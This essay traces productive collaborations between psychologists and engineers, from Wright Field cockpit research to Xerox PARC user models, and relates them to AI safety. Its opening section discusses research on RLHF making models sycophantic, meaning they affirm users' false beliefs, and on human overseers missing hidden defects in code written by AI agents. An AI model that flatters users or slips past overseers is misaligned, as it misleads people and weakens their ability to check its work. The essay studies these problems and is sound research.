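# What made past collaborations between behavioral scientists and engineers productive, and what this means for AI safety

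## What counts as a productive collaboration

Since the 1940s, behavioral scientists have worked with engineers on aircraft, computers, power plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Behavioral scientists, who include psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists, study how people think, decide and act, using experiments, measurement or observation. The engineers design and build the equipment or write the software, and they usually have the final say over what goes into it. Some of these collaborations changed what the engineers built, while others had little effect.

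The partnerships also gave rise to new fields. Engineering psychology, which emerged during the Second World War, studies human behavior in relation to machines, tools and jobs, so that designers can match these to what their users can and cannot do. Chapanis, one of the field's founders, gives roughly this definition in *Engineering Psychology*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s. Human factors, which Europeans more often call ergonomics, is the wider field that fits equipment and procedures to human abilities and limits, and it draws on anatomy and physiology as well as psychology. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *About HFES* defines it as having two aims, the well-being of people and the performance of the whole system. Human-computer interaction (HCI), which psychologists and computer scientists formed around 1980, studies and designs how people use computers. *HCI*, a curriculum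 outline from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), puts the interface at the center of the field. *A Moving Target*, Grudin's (2012) history of HCI, also includes researchers in management and library science who study computer use.

### Why AI safety raises the question again

AI developers now use people's judgments as a raw material. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human feedback. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From a large number of such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

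P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 percent. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The procedure does not separate what raters like from what is true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults of such data that longer answers look more helpful to raters and that raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases one error of this kind, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is false. If a user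 asserts something false and p is the share of the model's answers that agree before this stage of training, then light training raises agreement in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap between the reward model's average score for agreeing answers and its average score for correcting ones. Training therefore yields more agreement if raters' choices have taught the reward model to score agreement higher. For the same gap, a model that agrees half the time shifts about 25 times as far as one that agrees once in a hundred answers.

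Developers often check their data by measuring whether raters agree with one another. This catches a careless rater but misses a bias that all the raters share, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can produce such a bias. Raters also may not know their own preferences well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted an experiment in which psychologists asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped their choices. Fifty online raters compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, though it doesn't show how many real labels are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. In another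 experiment, Wu flipped labels at random and found that the usual accuracy measure barely reflected the damage. It fell by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the labels were flipped.

People must also supervise systems that may know more than they do, and research on how to do this is called scalable oversight. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of an invented language, first alone and then after questioning an AI model. The researchers told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone scored 75 percent, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. The model dated from 2023, and current systems are far stronger, so an unaided layperson has even less to add on questions of fact.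 Overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is difficult in a different way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked code that agents had written. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on those where they caught them.

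AI-based oversight often works better than simple human oversight, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges, but someone still has to judge whether a system's behavior is what people want, especially in unfamiliar situations. A machine has no independent authority on that question. Psychology and human factors have long studied how people judge, when they defer and what they overlook, which is why Irving and Askell called in 2019 for social scientists to join AI safety research. Whether such collaboration produces anything useful depends partly on how the two sides arrange their work, and earlier collaborations are the main source of experience with this.

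### Three tests

"Productive" can mean several things that do not always go together. Three tests keep them apart.

The first is uptake, which means that a behavioral finding changes a design, a training method or a decision. Speaking invitations and respectful citations do not count. The test deliberately leaves out whether the change was an improvement, so adopting a mistaken finding still counts. Scalable oversight has so far had little uptake, at least publicly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, although a laboratory could do so without disclosing it.

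The second test is whether at least one of the fields learns something new. Applying a rule from a handbook is not enough. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) gives an example from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In 1954 Henry Birmingham, an engineer, and Franklin Taylor, a psychologist, published a study of how people steer continuously controlled machines. To follow it, psychologists had to learn concepts from electrical engineering, which then became part of their own theory of manual control. Much legitimate work does not meet this test. Chapanis observed that practicing engineering psychologists spent a good part of their time trying things out for one machine at a time, and that they could find specific answers to only a small proportion of the questions they faced.

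The third test is durability, meaning that the arrangement outlived its founders or the crisis that created it. American psychologists' collaboration with engineers in the First World War failed this test. A few psychologists had worked on gas masks, binoculars and devices for locating submarines by sound, but Chapanis writes that researchers almost entirely abandoned this work after the armistice of 1918. Collaboration from the Second World War lasted longer. The US Army Air Forces set up a psychology branch at Wright Field in 1945, universities opened laboratories, and in 1956, as Vu and Proctor recount, the American Psychological Association recognized a division for the field that is still active. But even large programs could close. By Roscoe's account, the Air Force's Personnel and Training Research Center had laboratories at nine bases when the Air Force dismantled it in 1958. Most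 of its psychologists returned to universities and took their knowledge with them, so the closure counts against the arrangement's durability but is little evidence about the worth of the research.

A collaboration can pass one test of productivity and fail others. Suppose that a maker of railway control desks hires two psychologists after a collision. Within a month they find that controllers confuse two alarms with similar tones, and the engineers change one of them. The project passes the test of uptake but fails the other two. Neither field has learned anything, since any textbook on hearing would have predicted the confusion, and the company lets the contract lapse when the public inquiry closes. Suppose instead that the psychologists spend the year measuring how controllers' attention drifts over a night shift, and discover a pattern that nobody had described. Their paper becomes a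 standard reference in psychology, but the desks don't change. The company could present either project as a success, but a manager who wanted safer desks would choose the first, while a university department would probably prefer the second.

### What the historical record can support

People who took part in these fields wrote much of their history. Roscoe says his account rests "largely on my recollections" and on years of correspondence with colleagues. He was also the first doctoral student of Alexander Williams, whose laboratory at the University of Illinois features prominently in that account. Chapanis wrote the encyclopedia entry on a field whose first textbook he had coauthored. Grudin remarks that few of those who have written the history of HCI, himself included, are trained historians and that many were participants or witnesses, a background that yields "rich insights and questionable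 objectivity." Insiders remember things that no document records, such as whose advice the engineers took, but they also have an interest in concluding that their field mattered.

Archival studies, which work from papers written at the time, can correct this. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer and wartime research administrator, is famous for a 1945 essay that imagined a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents and inspired a generation of computer scientists. Far fewer people know that Bush had spent two decades secretly building machines with some of the same features, at great expense, and that none of them succeeded. Grudin takes that part of the story from a book by Colin Burke. Historians' accounts can be weak on technical content, though. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how the history of computing passed from technical experts to trained historians,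 to the dismay of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who missed that content. His complaint is partly justified when the question is uptake, because judging whether a finding changed a design requires understanding the design.

Two other kinds of evidence, team surveys and company statements, bear mainly on recent work. In a survey, researchers can ask the same questions about many projects, including obscure ones, but the answers record what members believe about their own team, and teams that have broken up are hard to reach. Company statements matter a good deal for AI because the companies hold most of the records, but the companies also choose which episodes to explain. Shapira and colleagues cite a statement in which OpenAI attributed a decline in its model's behavior to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term preferences. They treat it as consistent with their theory,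 but note that such evidence is mostly observational and does not show whether the fault lay in the reward model, the method of optimizing against it, or both.

Failures leave fewer records than successes. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) explains this through the work of Jerker Denrell, who studies how managers learn from other firms. Companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, and information about those strategies becomes scarce. Suppose 100 laboratories seat their psychologists among the engineers and another 100 keep them in a separate department. In the first group, 20 laboratories achieve a great deal, worth 10 points each, and 80 achieve nothing and shut down. In the second group, all 100 achieve a modest 2 points and survive. Both groups average 2 points, but a historian who visits only the surviving laboratories will find scores of 10 and 2 and conclude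 that shared seating makes laboratories far more productive.

The causes of even a well-documented success remain partly unclear. In HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015), a historian describes interviewing people about charitable foundations' role in the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Nearly all were fairly sure that the foundations had made a difference, but hardly any could say what it was or trace it to a particular grant.

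A case can show more when it contains its own comparison. Roscoe describes wartime pilots who kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. In 1943 Chapanis noticed that the two controls in these aircraft were side by side and nearly identical. In the C-47 transport, whose crews did not make the mistake, the controls were apart and worked differently. Putting a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other ended the errors, according to Roscoe, who was writing half a century later and gives no accident counts. Still, the contrast between aircraft and the change after the fix both point to the controls as the cause. They do not establish that it took a psychologist to see the problem, or whether the engineers acted because of Chapanis's position, the quality of his argument or the pressure of the war.

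Those last questions concern the arrangement, and nobody randomly assigned psychologists to some wartime laboratories and not others. A single case can show the steps by which a finding reached a design. It can also refute a sweeping claim. For example, one collaboration that flourished without a legal requirement proves that such a requirement is not always necessary. Several cases can narrow the possibilities further if they differ in money, urgency and organization. But they are not enough to estimate the odds that an arrangement will work in an AI company, because that would require a count of the organizations that tried it and gave up.

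## A psychology unit beside the aircraft engineers

The Psychology Branch at Wright Field, the US Army Air Forces' engineering center near Dayton, Ohio, worked next door to the people who designed aircraft equipment, but had none of its own to build. The Air Forces ordered its creation in May 1945 and opened it on 1 July as part of the Aero Medical Laboratory. Paul Fitts, a psychologist and lieutenant colonel, ran it until 1949. His successor, Walter Grether, had been there almost from the start and later wrote a history of the branch's first 40 years for the parent laboratory's fiftieth anniversary. *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995) reprints that history. It is an insider's recollection, but it describes failures as well as successes, and reports from the 1940s support parts of it.

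During the war, most of the Air Forces' psychologists had selected and trained people to suit the aircraft. Even so, pilots and navigators made mistakes that destroyed aircraft, and bombing was far less accurate than the equipment allowed. Fitts thought that psychologists and engineers had both neglected the design of the machine. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, the unit's first book, Fitts (1947) wrote that engineers knew equipment should suit its operator but usually lacked the data to design it that way. Fitts (1949) later wrote in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that psychologists had usually accepted the engineers' work as a "fait accompli" and merely helped people adapt to it.

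### Problems, money and staff

The psychologists found their problems by visiting four nearby laboratories, whose engineers were responsible for radios and landing systems, aircraft instruments, crew stations, and gunsights and radar. Grether recalls that the engineers talked freely about operators' difficulties once they understood that the psychologists had not come to develop equipment on their "turf". The psychologists could answer some questions from existing research, turned others into experiments, and saw no way to answer still others. They also turned down a request to supervise research on extrasensory perception as a possible substitute for radio.

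The understanding about who did which job probably made it easier for engineers to be candid, since they could admit that an instrument confused pilots without losing the job of redesigning it. It also left the psychologists dependent on the engineers to act. The psychologists rarely produced finished equipment themselves. One exception was a plotter, a tool navigators use to draw and measure courses on a chart. Julien Christensen, a former navigator, tested several designs and then devised a better one, which the Air Force made standard. Christensen also flew on B-29 bombers, mostly over the Arctic, to record how navigators spent their time. On 15-hour flights, he noted every five seconds what they were doing.

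Fitts had an argument for engineers who doubted that the operator deserved this much attention. If the errors of the machine and the operator are independent, their squares add up:

(total error)² = (machine error)² + (operator error)²

In Fitts's example, the machine's typical error is 10 and the operator's is 50, which gives a total of 51. Eliminating the machine's error would reduce the total only to 50, or by 2 percent. Halving the operator's error would reduce it to about 27.

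Some of the money came from the engineers too. Other projects in the Aero Medical Laboratory transferred spare funds to the branch, and other Wright Field laboratories paid it to supervise research in their own areas. Grether says that the psychologists were "literally deluged with funds" and were soon writing contracts for universities. The laboratories that paid for studies had a reason to read them, but Grether does not say whether these studies were used more than the others.

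Roscoe counts 21 officers, 25 enlisted men and 10 civilians in the first year. Most had come from the wartime selection program, and many soon left for universities. Their replacements included pilots, navigators and bombardiers. Grether valued them for their knowledge of flying, though some had no training in psychology. The branch also had its own aircraft for experiments. The engineers already trusted the laboratory's anthropologists, who measured airmen's bodies, and Fitts credits the anthropologists with having "paved the way" for psychologists.

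Wright Field's administrators treated the new psychologists as project engineers, requiring them to keep record books for inspectors and write up experiments as Memorandum Reports, a format designed for developing and evaluating products. Grether found the format quite inappropriate for science, and after a few years Wright Field introduced a more suitable one. But the old format let a busy engineer find out quickly what they wanted, a merit Grether does not mention. The psychologists' 1947 report on instrument errors put the purpose, findings, conclusions and recommendations on the first three pages, named the laboratories that should respond, and left the method to an appendix.

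The arrangement lasted, and by 1995 the branch had become a division with 86 government staff and about 170 contractors on site. Roughly 30 percent of its work was solving problems that customers brought to it, and the customers paid for most of that work.

### What pilots reported

In late 1945 Fitts and Richard Jones, a captain and pilot in the branch, began asking pilots about their mistakes. They recorded individual interviews with 50 pilots and interviewed another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also gave printed forms to serving pilots and to former pilots at universities. They asked each pilot to describe in detail an error he had made or had watched someone else make. They kept the reports anonymous, rejected secondhand accounts, and sorted the errors by their likely psychological cause. Fitts considered this method a way to find problems that controlled experiments should then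 study.

Their first report covered 460 errors in operating controls. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, quotes its premise that a great many accidents result from "the manner in which equipment is designed and where it is placed". An undated newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, breaks down the errors in an Air Force study that is almost certainly this one. In half of them, the pilot operated the wrong control. In nearly a fifth, he moved a control too far, not far enough or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth, he forgot to do something. In the rest, he moved a control the wrong way, moved it unintentionally or could not reach it. About a fifth of all errors involved the group of four engine levers, and one in eight involved confusing the flap and wheel controls.

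The second report covered 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, divided them into nine categories:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or with a pointer and a rotating dial | 18% | Reading the altimeter 1,000 feet too high |
| Reversing the meaning of an indication | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
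| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking a hand movement as the order to retract the wheels |
| Failing to see the markings clearly | 14% | Poor lighting or worn numerals |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | 13% | Confusing engine pressure with engine speed |
| Relying on an instrument that was not working | 9% | Following a failed flight indicator |
| Misreading a scale | 6% | Taking an 8 on the compass for 8 degrees when it meant 80 |
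| Suffering an illusion | 5% | Body sensations that conflicted with the instruments |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 4% | Not looking at the fuel gauge before takeoff |

The most common single mistake was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. Thirty-six pilots described it, and in most of the altimeter errors the pilot believed he was higher than he was. In one account, a B-29 pilot practicing landings at night flew 1,000 feet lower than he thought and hit the ground short of the runway.

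Engineers were customarily held responsible for mechanical failures, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations for pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones argued that engineers were also responsible for many of the pilots' errors. Their best evidence was that experienced pilots made them. The pilot in command made 125 of the 270 instrument errors, and cadets made only 48. Beginners were therefore not the only ones who made such mistakes, but the figures don't show whether experience helped, because that depends on how much each group flew.

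The studies could not show how many errors were the designer's fault. Fitts and Jones wrote that the instrument study rested on an "assumption" that design was to blame. The shares they reported cover only errors that people noticed, remembered and either survived or witnessed, so they are not accident rates. To show that a particular dial caused errors, someone had to test it against another dial. Fitts and Jones expected good design to eliminate most instrument errors, but only after much more research. They therefore asked three engineering laboratories to review ten specific suggestions and five to comment on which research questions were worth answering. They also sent copies to aircraft manufacturers, instrument makers, airlines and the pilots' association.

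Four decades later, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions for drivers and computer users. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors.

### From shaped knobs to standard cockpits

Each type of aircraft had its own cockpit layout, so a pilot who changed types could easily reach for the wrong lever. One remedy was to put the main controls in the same place in every aircraft. Another was shape coding, which gives each control a knob that a pilot can recognize by touch.

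The psychologists supplied data for both. William Jenkins tested which knobs people could tell apart by touch alone. Fitts and Clarke Crannell measured how accurately pilots could reach toward 24 areas, and Melvin Warrick studied which way people prefer an indicator to move when they turn a knob that lies in a different plane. For the instrument panel, Fitts, Jones and John Milton recorded pilots' eye movements during landing approaches, which helped the Air Force agree on a standard arrangement of the six basic flight instruments.

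The Crew Stations Branch, a group of engineers in the neighboring Aircraft Laboratory, did most of the work of putting these changes into cockpits. Grether credits that branch, though he had reason to favor his own, and describes the psychologists' part as "technical input". He says the changes largely eliminated this source of error in later aircraft, but he gives no accident figures. The psychologists also had allies among the officers. Fitts thanked Lieutenant Colonel R. V. Garrett and Major Richard Crane, who had long advocated simpler, standard cockpits. Garrett is almost certainly the Robert V. Garrett who later argued for standard cockpits in the newspaper, as an accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board.

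Popular accounts give most of the credit to Alphonse Chapanis. UX Magazine's *Pilot Error Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come* says he introduced shape coding because manufacturers could not move the controls further apart on existing aircraft. According to Walsh, the rubber wheel and wedge Chapanis attached to the two levers "virtually eliminated" the confusion that had contributed to B-17 bomber crashes.

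Parts of this story are well supported. Chapanis joined the Aero Medical Laboratory in 1942 as its first psychologist, and Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* confirms that he noticed the B-17's easily confused switches, but it does not mention a fix or a fall in accidents. Sources closer to the events mention even less of it. Fitts's 1947 preface thanks more than a dozen people who had advanced equipment research, but not Chapanis, and Grether leaves him out of his account of shape coding. The foreword to *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947) summarizes his wartime work as research on psychophysical problems in flying and on vision in aircraft design. These omissions don't disprove the story, since Fitts and Grether were describing their own branch and Chapanis left for Johns Hopkins University at the start of 1946.

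The claim that the fix ended the problem is harder to defend. Pilots in the study that began in late 1945 still reported many cases of confusing the flap and wheel controls. Some of these errors may have been years old, but according to the newspaper article, also from after the war, most airplanes still had the two controls in the same area, sometimes with the same shape. Any wartime fix must have reached only some of the aircraft.

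The B-17's part in the story is also somewhat doubtful. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a discussion on an enthusiasts' forum, someone who flies in a surviving B-17G posted a photograph of its guarded switches, which have no special shapes. Another member thought the B-25 was a more likely case because its two levers were next to each other. One preserved aircraft is weak evidence about the 1943 fleet, but the popular accounts include no accident counts that would counter it. Chapanis probably noticed the confusion and may well have had some aircraft modified, but the lasting standard owed more to later experiments by other psychologists and to engineers who had authority over the cockpit.

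### The altimeter and other findings that engineers did not adopt

The standard altimeter had to show altitudes up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or about 2,000 positions on a dial less than three inches across. It used three pointers, one each for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. At 3,900 feet, the hundreds pointer was at 9 and the thousands pointer had almost reached 4, so a hurried pilot could easily read 4,900.

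Grether followed up the pilots' reports by testing nine altitude displays on pilots and college students. They were slow to read the three-pointer dial and often got it wrong, most commonly by reading exactly 1,000 feet too high. They read another design quickly and with almost no errors. It had a single pointer that went around once every 1,000 feet and a counter, like a car's odometer, that showed the thousands. Grether recommended it, and researchers in other laboratories got similar results. Grether believed the old dial explained many unsolved accidents in which aircraft had struck mountains just below the peak or landed short of the runway.

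The engineers responsible for altimeters kept the three pointers because the mechanism was reliable. They changed the display about 20 years later, when they had to redesign the instrument anyway because air traffic control required altimeters that could transmit altitude to the ground automatically. The better display became standard in most military and commercial aircraft.

Shaped knobs succeeded much sooner than the new altimeter, although the evidence for the altimeter was also strong. Grether had compared several designs directly, and other researchers had confirmed his result. The findings on the altimeter were harder to act on. A new knob left the mechanism behind it unchanged, but the new altimeter required engineers to give up a mechanism they trusted. They would be blamed if a replacement failed in flight, whereas pilots were still customarily blamed for misreading a dial. Cockpit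 standardization also had military advocates and a group of engineers already working on it. The psychologists could only recommend a new altimeter, since contracts did not require human factors work until later.

Engineers were sometimes right to reject a change that experiments supported. On the standard artificial horizon, a moving bar represents the horizon and the aircraft symbol stays still. Pilots tended to treat the bar as the aircraft and so corrected in the wrong direction. Experiments by R. B. Loucks at the School of Aviation Medicine, by a British researcher and by John Gardner at Wright Field all found it more natural for the aircraft symbol to move. The instrument engineers never seriously considered the change, and Grether later thought they were probably right. The later standard instrument, a stabilized sphere, could show every position an aircraft might take, and as far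 as he knew a moving-aircraft display could not. The experiments had measured how naturally people read the display, but the instrument also had to work when the aircraft was upside down.

Even when engineers requested a study, its results were not always used. The Armament Laboratory asked the branch to test two new sets of controls for a B-29 gunsight that gunners found awkward. One set was clearly better than the original, but nobody installed it because the B-29 seemed unlikely to fight again, though it was bombing Korea by 1950. There were also questions the psychologists could not answer with their methods. People often asked them how long a pilot could safely fly on instruments alone. The psychologists had pilots fly 14-hour missions, stopping only to refuel, and found no significant decline in performance, although the pilots were plainly tired and one of them hit another car while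 backing out of his parking space.

### Wartime laboratories at Cambridge and Harvard

The Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge University began working on the design of aircraft and armored vehicles in 1939, six years before Fitts's branch opened. Under Frederic Bartlett, Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch, while Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick studied how they steer and whether a control should move in the same direction as its display. Fitts talked with Bartlett several times in the summer of 1945 and examined the unit's equipment and methods. His branch at Wright Field then studied the relation between controls and displays as well.

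Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory worked on the narrower problem of helping aircrews understand one another over the noise. Roscoe describes how its researchers tested intercoms in a B-17 at 5,000 and 35,000 feet. They found that speech became clearer if the equipment cut off the loudest peaks, which come from vowels, and then amplified the rest, so that the weaker consonants came through. Grether credits the laboratory with significantly improving the design of radio communication systems, so a university group could influence equipment without sharing a site with the engineers. Its subject probably helped, because the proportion of words a listener understands measures the intercom as well as the listener, and a radio engineer can use that measure directly.

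Most psychologists had no such advantage. Chapanis and colleagues, who worked at a Navy laboratory at Johns Hopkins, judged in 1947 that much of the wartime work on people and machines had begun "too late to do any real good". They also had "a hard time" explaining their field to design engineers, whom they called their potential customers. They responded by giving ten lectures to naval engineering officers, who would later have to use the research. Close contact like that at Wright Field remained unusual. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) planned a joint research program for air traffic control. In its foreword, the psychologist Morris Viteles wrote that designers had neglected human limits for so long because engineers and the scientists who studied operators had worked "in almost complete insulation from one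 another".

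## User models that engineers could calculate with

Psychologists who studied computers in the early 1970s rarely had a measure as useful to engineers as the one Harvard's wartime researchers had used for intercoms. According to Reeves's *Human-computer interaction as science*, laboratories of the time usually waited until they had designed and built an interface to test whether people could use it. In 1974 a small group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California set out to describe the computer user precisely enough for a designer to calculate on paper how long a task would take on a machine nobody had built. Such a description is called a user model.

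### A psychology project inside Xerox

Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the group in January 1971 while he was a consultant to PARC. He and Herbert Simon had developed information-processing psychology, which treats thinking as a series of steps performed on symbols, much like a computer program. In the proposal, Newell promised a "substantial payoff (in dollars)", according to *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023), a history that draws on his papers. He also regretted that graduate students in artificial intelligence learned no cognitive psychology, and hoped the group would bring the subject into computer science.

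The Applied Information-Processing Psychology Project began three years later, when two of Newell's doctoral students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, came to PARC. Newell consulted three or four days a month. The psychologists at Wright Field had collected their problems from the engineers next door, but this group arrived with a theory and needed a task to apply it to. The group and PARC agreed on text editing. Xerox made copiers and hoped to sell equipment for the "office of the future", where a secretary could correct a stored file instead of retyping a whole draft.

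The group first studied colleagues at PARC, who edited a manuscript on a computer while thinking aloud. From video recordings, the researchers noted the time, the person's words, gaze and keystrokes, and anything else that happened. They then divided the work into operations such as "look-at" and "choose", each lasting between half a second and five seconds. If each kind of operation takes a fairly constant time, a designer can predict how long any task made up of them will take. Larry Tesler, a PARC computer scientist, had studied secretarial editing more simply the year before, by watching a secretary, Sylvia Adams, use a prototype editor and asking her what she thought of it.

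Card and Moran soon disagreed about what kind of science they were doing. In March 1975 Card proposed a catalog of standard operations and circulated texts on industrial engineering as examples to follow. Some of these used "Therbligs", the 18 elementary motions into which Frank and Lillian Gilbreth had divided manual work early in the 20th century. Card thought the time needed to get a job done was a good all-round measure. In a memo that May, Moran argued that psychologists should instead develop a theory that informed design choices, without trying to predict everything a user did. Moran described the group's dilemma as "being psychologists or being time-study hacks" and warned of "megalomodelomania", a compulsion to build complete models of the user. Moran wanted the group to abandon Card's approach, but general models of the user remained one of the group's main goals into the early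 1980s.

Each had a reasonable case. An engineer can easily weigh a time in seconds against a price or a processor's speed. But a model of time alone leaves out whether people find a system pleasant or do better work with it.

In December 1976 the group circulated its first PARC report, which compared ten models of manuscript editing at different levels of detail. The main experiment had one participant, a highly skilled secretary identified as Subject 13, who worked on a manuscript for about 20 minutes. When the group submitted the study to the journal *Cognitive Psychology* in 1978, a referee pointed out that Subject 13 typed 103 words a minute, which few people can do. The referee also doubted that the work was routine, since secretaries often have to puzzle out an author's handwriting. The journal published the paper in 1980, after the researchers added computer scientists as participants.

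### Fitts's law and the mouse

A narrower study that Card worked on with Betty Burr and William English gave Xerox a clearer answer. English was an engineer who had helped invent the mouse in Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in the 1960s. He and Engelbart had already found that the mouse was faster than several other pointing devices. Card, quoted by Reeves, said that more comparisons like this would not have helped much, because English "did not really know why" one design worked better than another.

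In *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, Card, English and Burr (1978) compared four devices for selecting text on a screen. They recruited five Stanford undergraduates with little or no computer experience and later excluded one who was much slower than the rest. The students selected highlighted words and phrases at five distances and in four sizes. They practiced with each device for 1,200 to 1,800 selections, by which point most had stopped improving.

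| Device | Average time per selection | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.66 seconds | 5% |
| Joystick | 1.83 seconds | 11% |
| Text keys, which jump by character, word, line or paragraph | 2.26 seconds | 9% |
| Step keys, which move the cursor up, down, left or right | 2.51 seconds | 13% |

The times include reaching for the device but leave out selections that went wrong.

To explain the ranking, the researchers turned to a relation that Paul Fitts, the first head of the Wright Field branch, had published in 1954. Fitts's law gives the time a person needs to move a hand to a target. They used this version of it:

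T = K₀ + K × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the target and S is its size. K₀ is a fixed time, which for the mouse includes adjusting the grip and pressing the button. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits, and K is the extra time for each bit. Because of the logarithm, doubling the distance to a small target adds about the same time whether the move grows from 2 to 4 centimeters or from 8 to 16.

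For the mouse, K₀ was 1.03 seconds and K was 0.096 seconds. A five-letter word was about 1.2 centimeters wide on this screen, so selecting one from 8 centimeters away should take 1.03 + 0.096 × 2.8, or 1.30 seconds. Reaching for the mouse took another 0.36 seconds, for a total of 1.66 seconds. English and Engelbart had measured 1.68 seconds for words of that length in a different laboratory a decade earlier.

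For a company deciding what to build, the value of K mattered most. People who point with a finger or a stylus need about 0.08 seconds per bit, only slightly less than the students needed with the mouse. The part of pointing time that depended on the target was therefore mostly due to eye-hand coordination, which no new device could speed up. Card and colleagues calculated that an ideal device would be at most about 5 percent faster than the mouse, even for a single character 16 centimeters away. (They divided 16 centimeters by one character instead of by the character's width, 0.25 centimeters. With consistent units the margin is about 6 percent, which hardly changes the conclusion.) Comparing the four devices in a contest could only have ranked them, while the equation also made it possible to estimate how little a new device could gain.

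The mouse had drawbacks. Its error rate rose to 9 percent when the target was a single character, and beginners were often bewildered when the mouse ran into the side of the keyboard, until someone told them to pick it up and put it down elsewhere.

Computer History Museum's *Stuart Card* calls the study a major factor in Xerox's decision to sell the mouse. The tribute is short and cites no company records, but the claim is plausible because English, one of the mouse's designers, took part in the research and already knew and believed the results. According to MacKenzie (2008), in *Reflections on Card, English, and Burr, 1978*, the study was also the first to use Fitts's law in the new field of human-computer interaction, and dozens of papers have used it since. Researchers can combine the law with the frequencies of letter pairs in English, for example, to predict how fast people will type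 on a small keyboard that exists only as a drawing.

### Adding up keystrokes

Pointing is only part of most computer work. To cover the rest, the PARC group divided a user's knowledge of a task into goals, operators, methods and selection rules, or GOMS. A goal is something the person wants to achieve, such as deleting a word. An operator is an elementary action, such as pressing a key or looking at the manuscript. A method is a practiced sequence of operators that achieves the goal, and a selection rule determines which method the person uses when several would work. People often have many methods to choose from. The text keys in the mouse experiment, for example, offered 26 methods of moving the cursor to a target.

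The keystroke-level model, which the group published in 1980, is a simpler relative of GOMS. The designer chooses the method, writes down every action a practiced user would take and adds up standard times for them. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, a guide for designers, gives these values:

- K, pressing a key: 0.28 seconds for an average typist who is not a secretary
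- P, pointing with the mouse: 1.1 seconds
- B, pressing or releasing the mouse button: 0.1 seconds
- H, moving a hand between keyboard and mouse: 0.4 seconds
- M, a short pause for routine thought: 1.2 seconds

A writer with both hands on the keyboard has two ways to delete a word that begins four words back. One is to double-click the word and press Delete. The other is to hold down Control, tap the left arrow four times to move back four words, and press Delete with Control still down, which in many editors removes the whole word.

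| Step | With the mouse | With the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Find the word and decide to delete it | M = 1.20 | M = 1.20 |
| Reach for the mouse | H = 0.40 | |
| Get to the word | P = 1.10 | 5K = 1.40 |
| Double-click | 4B = 0.40 | |
| Return to the keyboard | H = 0.40 | |
| Press Delete | K = 0.28 | K = 0.28 |
| Total | 3.78 seconds | 2.88 seconds |

The keyboard is faster by 0.9 seconds. Each additional word requires another 0.28-second tap, so the keyboard stays faster up to a distance of seven words, and the mouse is faster beyond that.

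The result depends on how much thinking the analyst assumes. If the writer pauses once to check that the cursor has reached the right word, the keyboard method takes 4.08 seconds and is then the slower of the two. Kieras says the hardest part of the modeling method is deciding how many such pauses to include and where. He advises applying the same rules to both designs, because a consistent error affects the comparison less than an inconsistent one. The basic times are better established. Olson and Olson (1990), in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS*, report that later research confirmed the original set and added to it.

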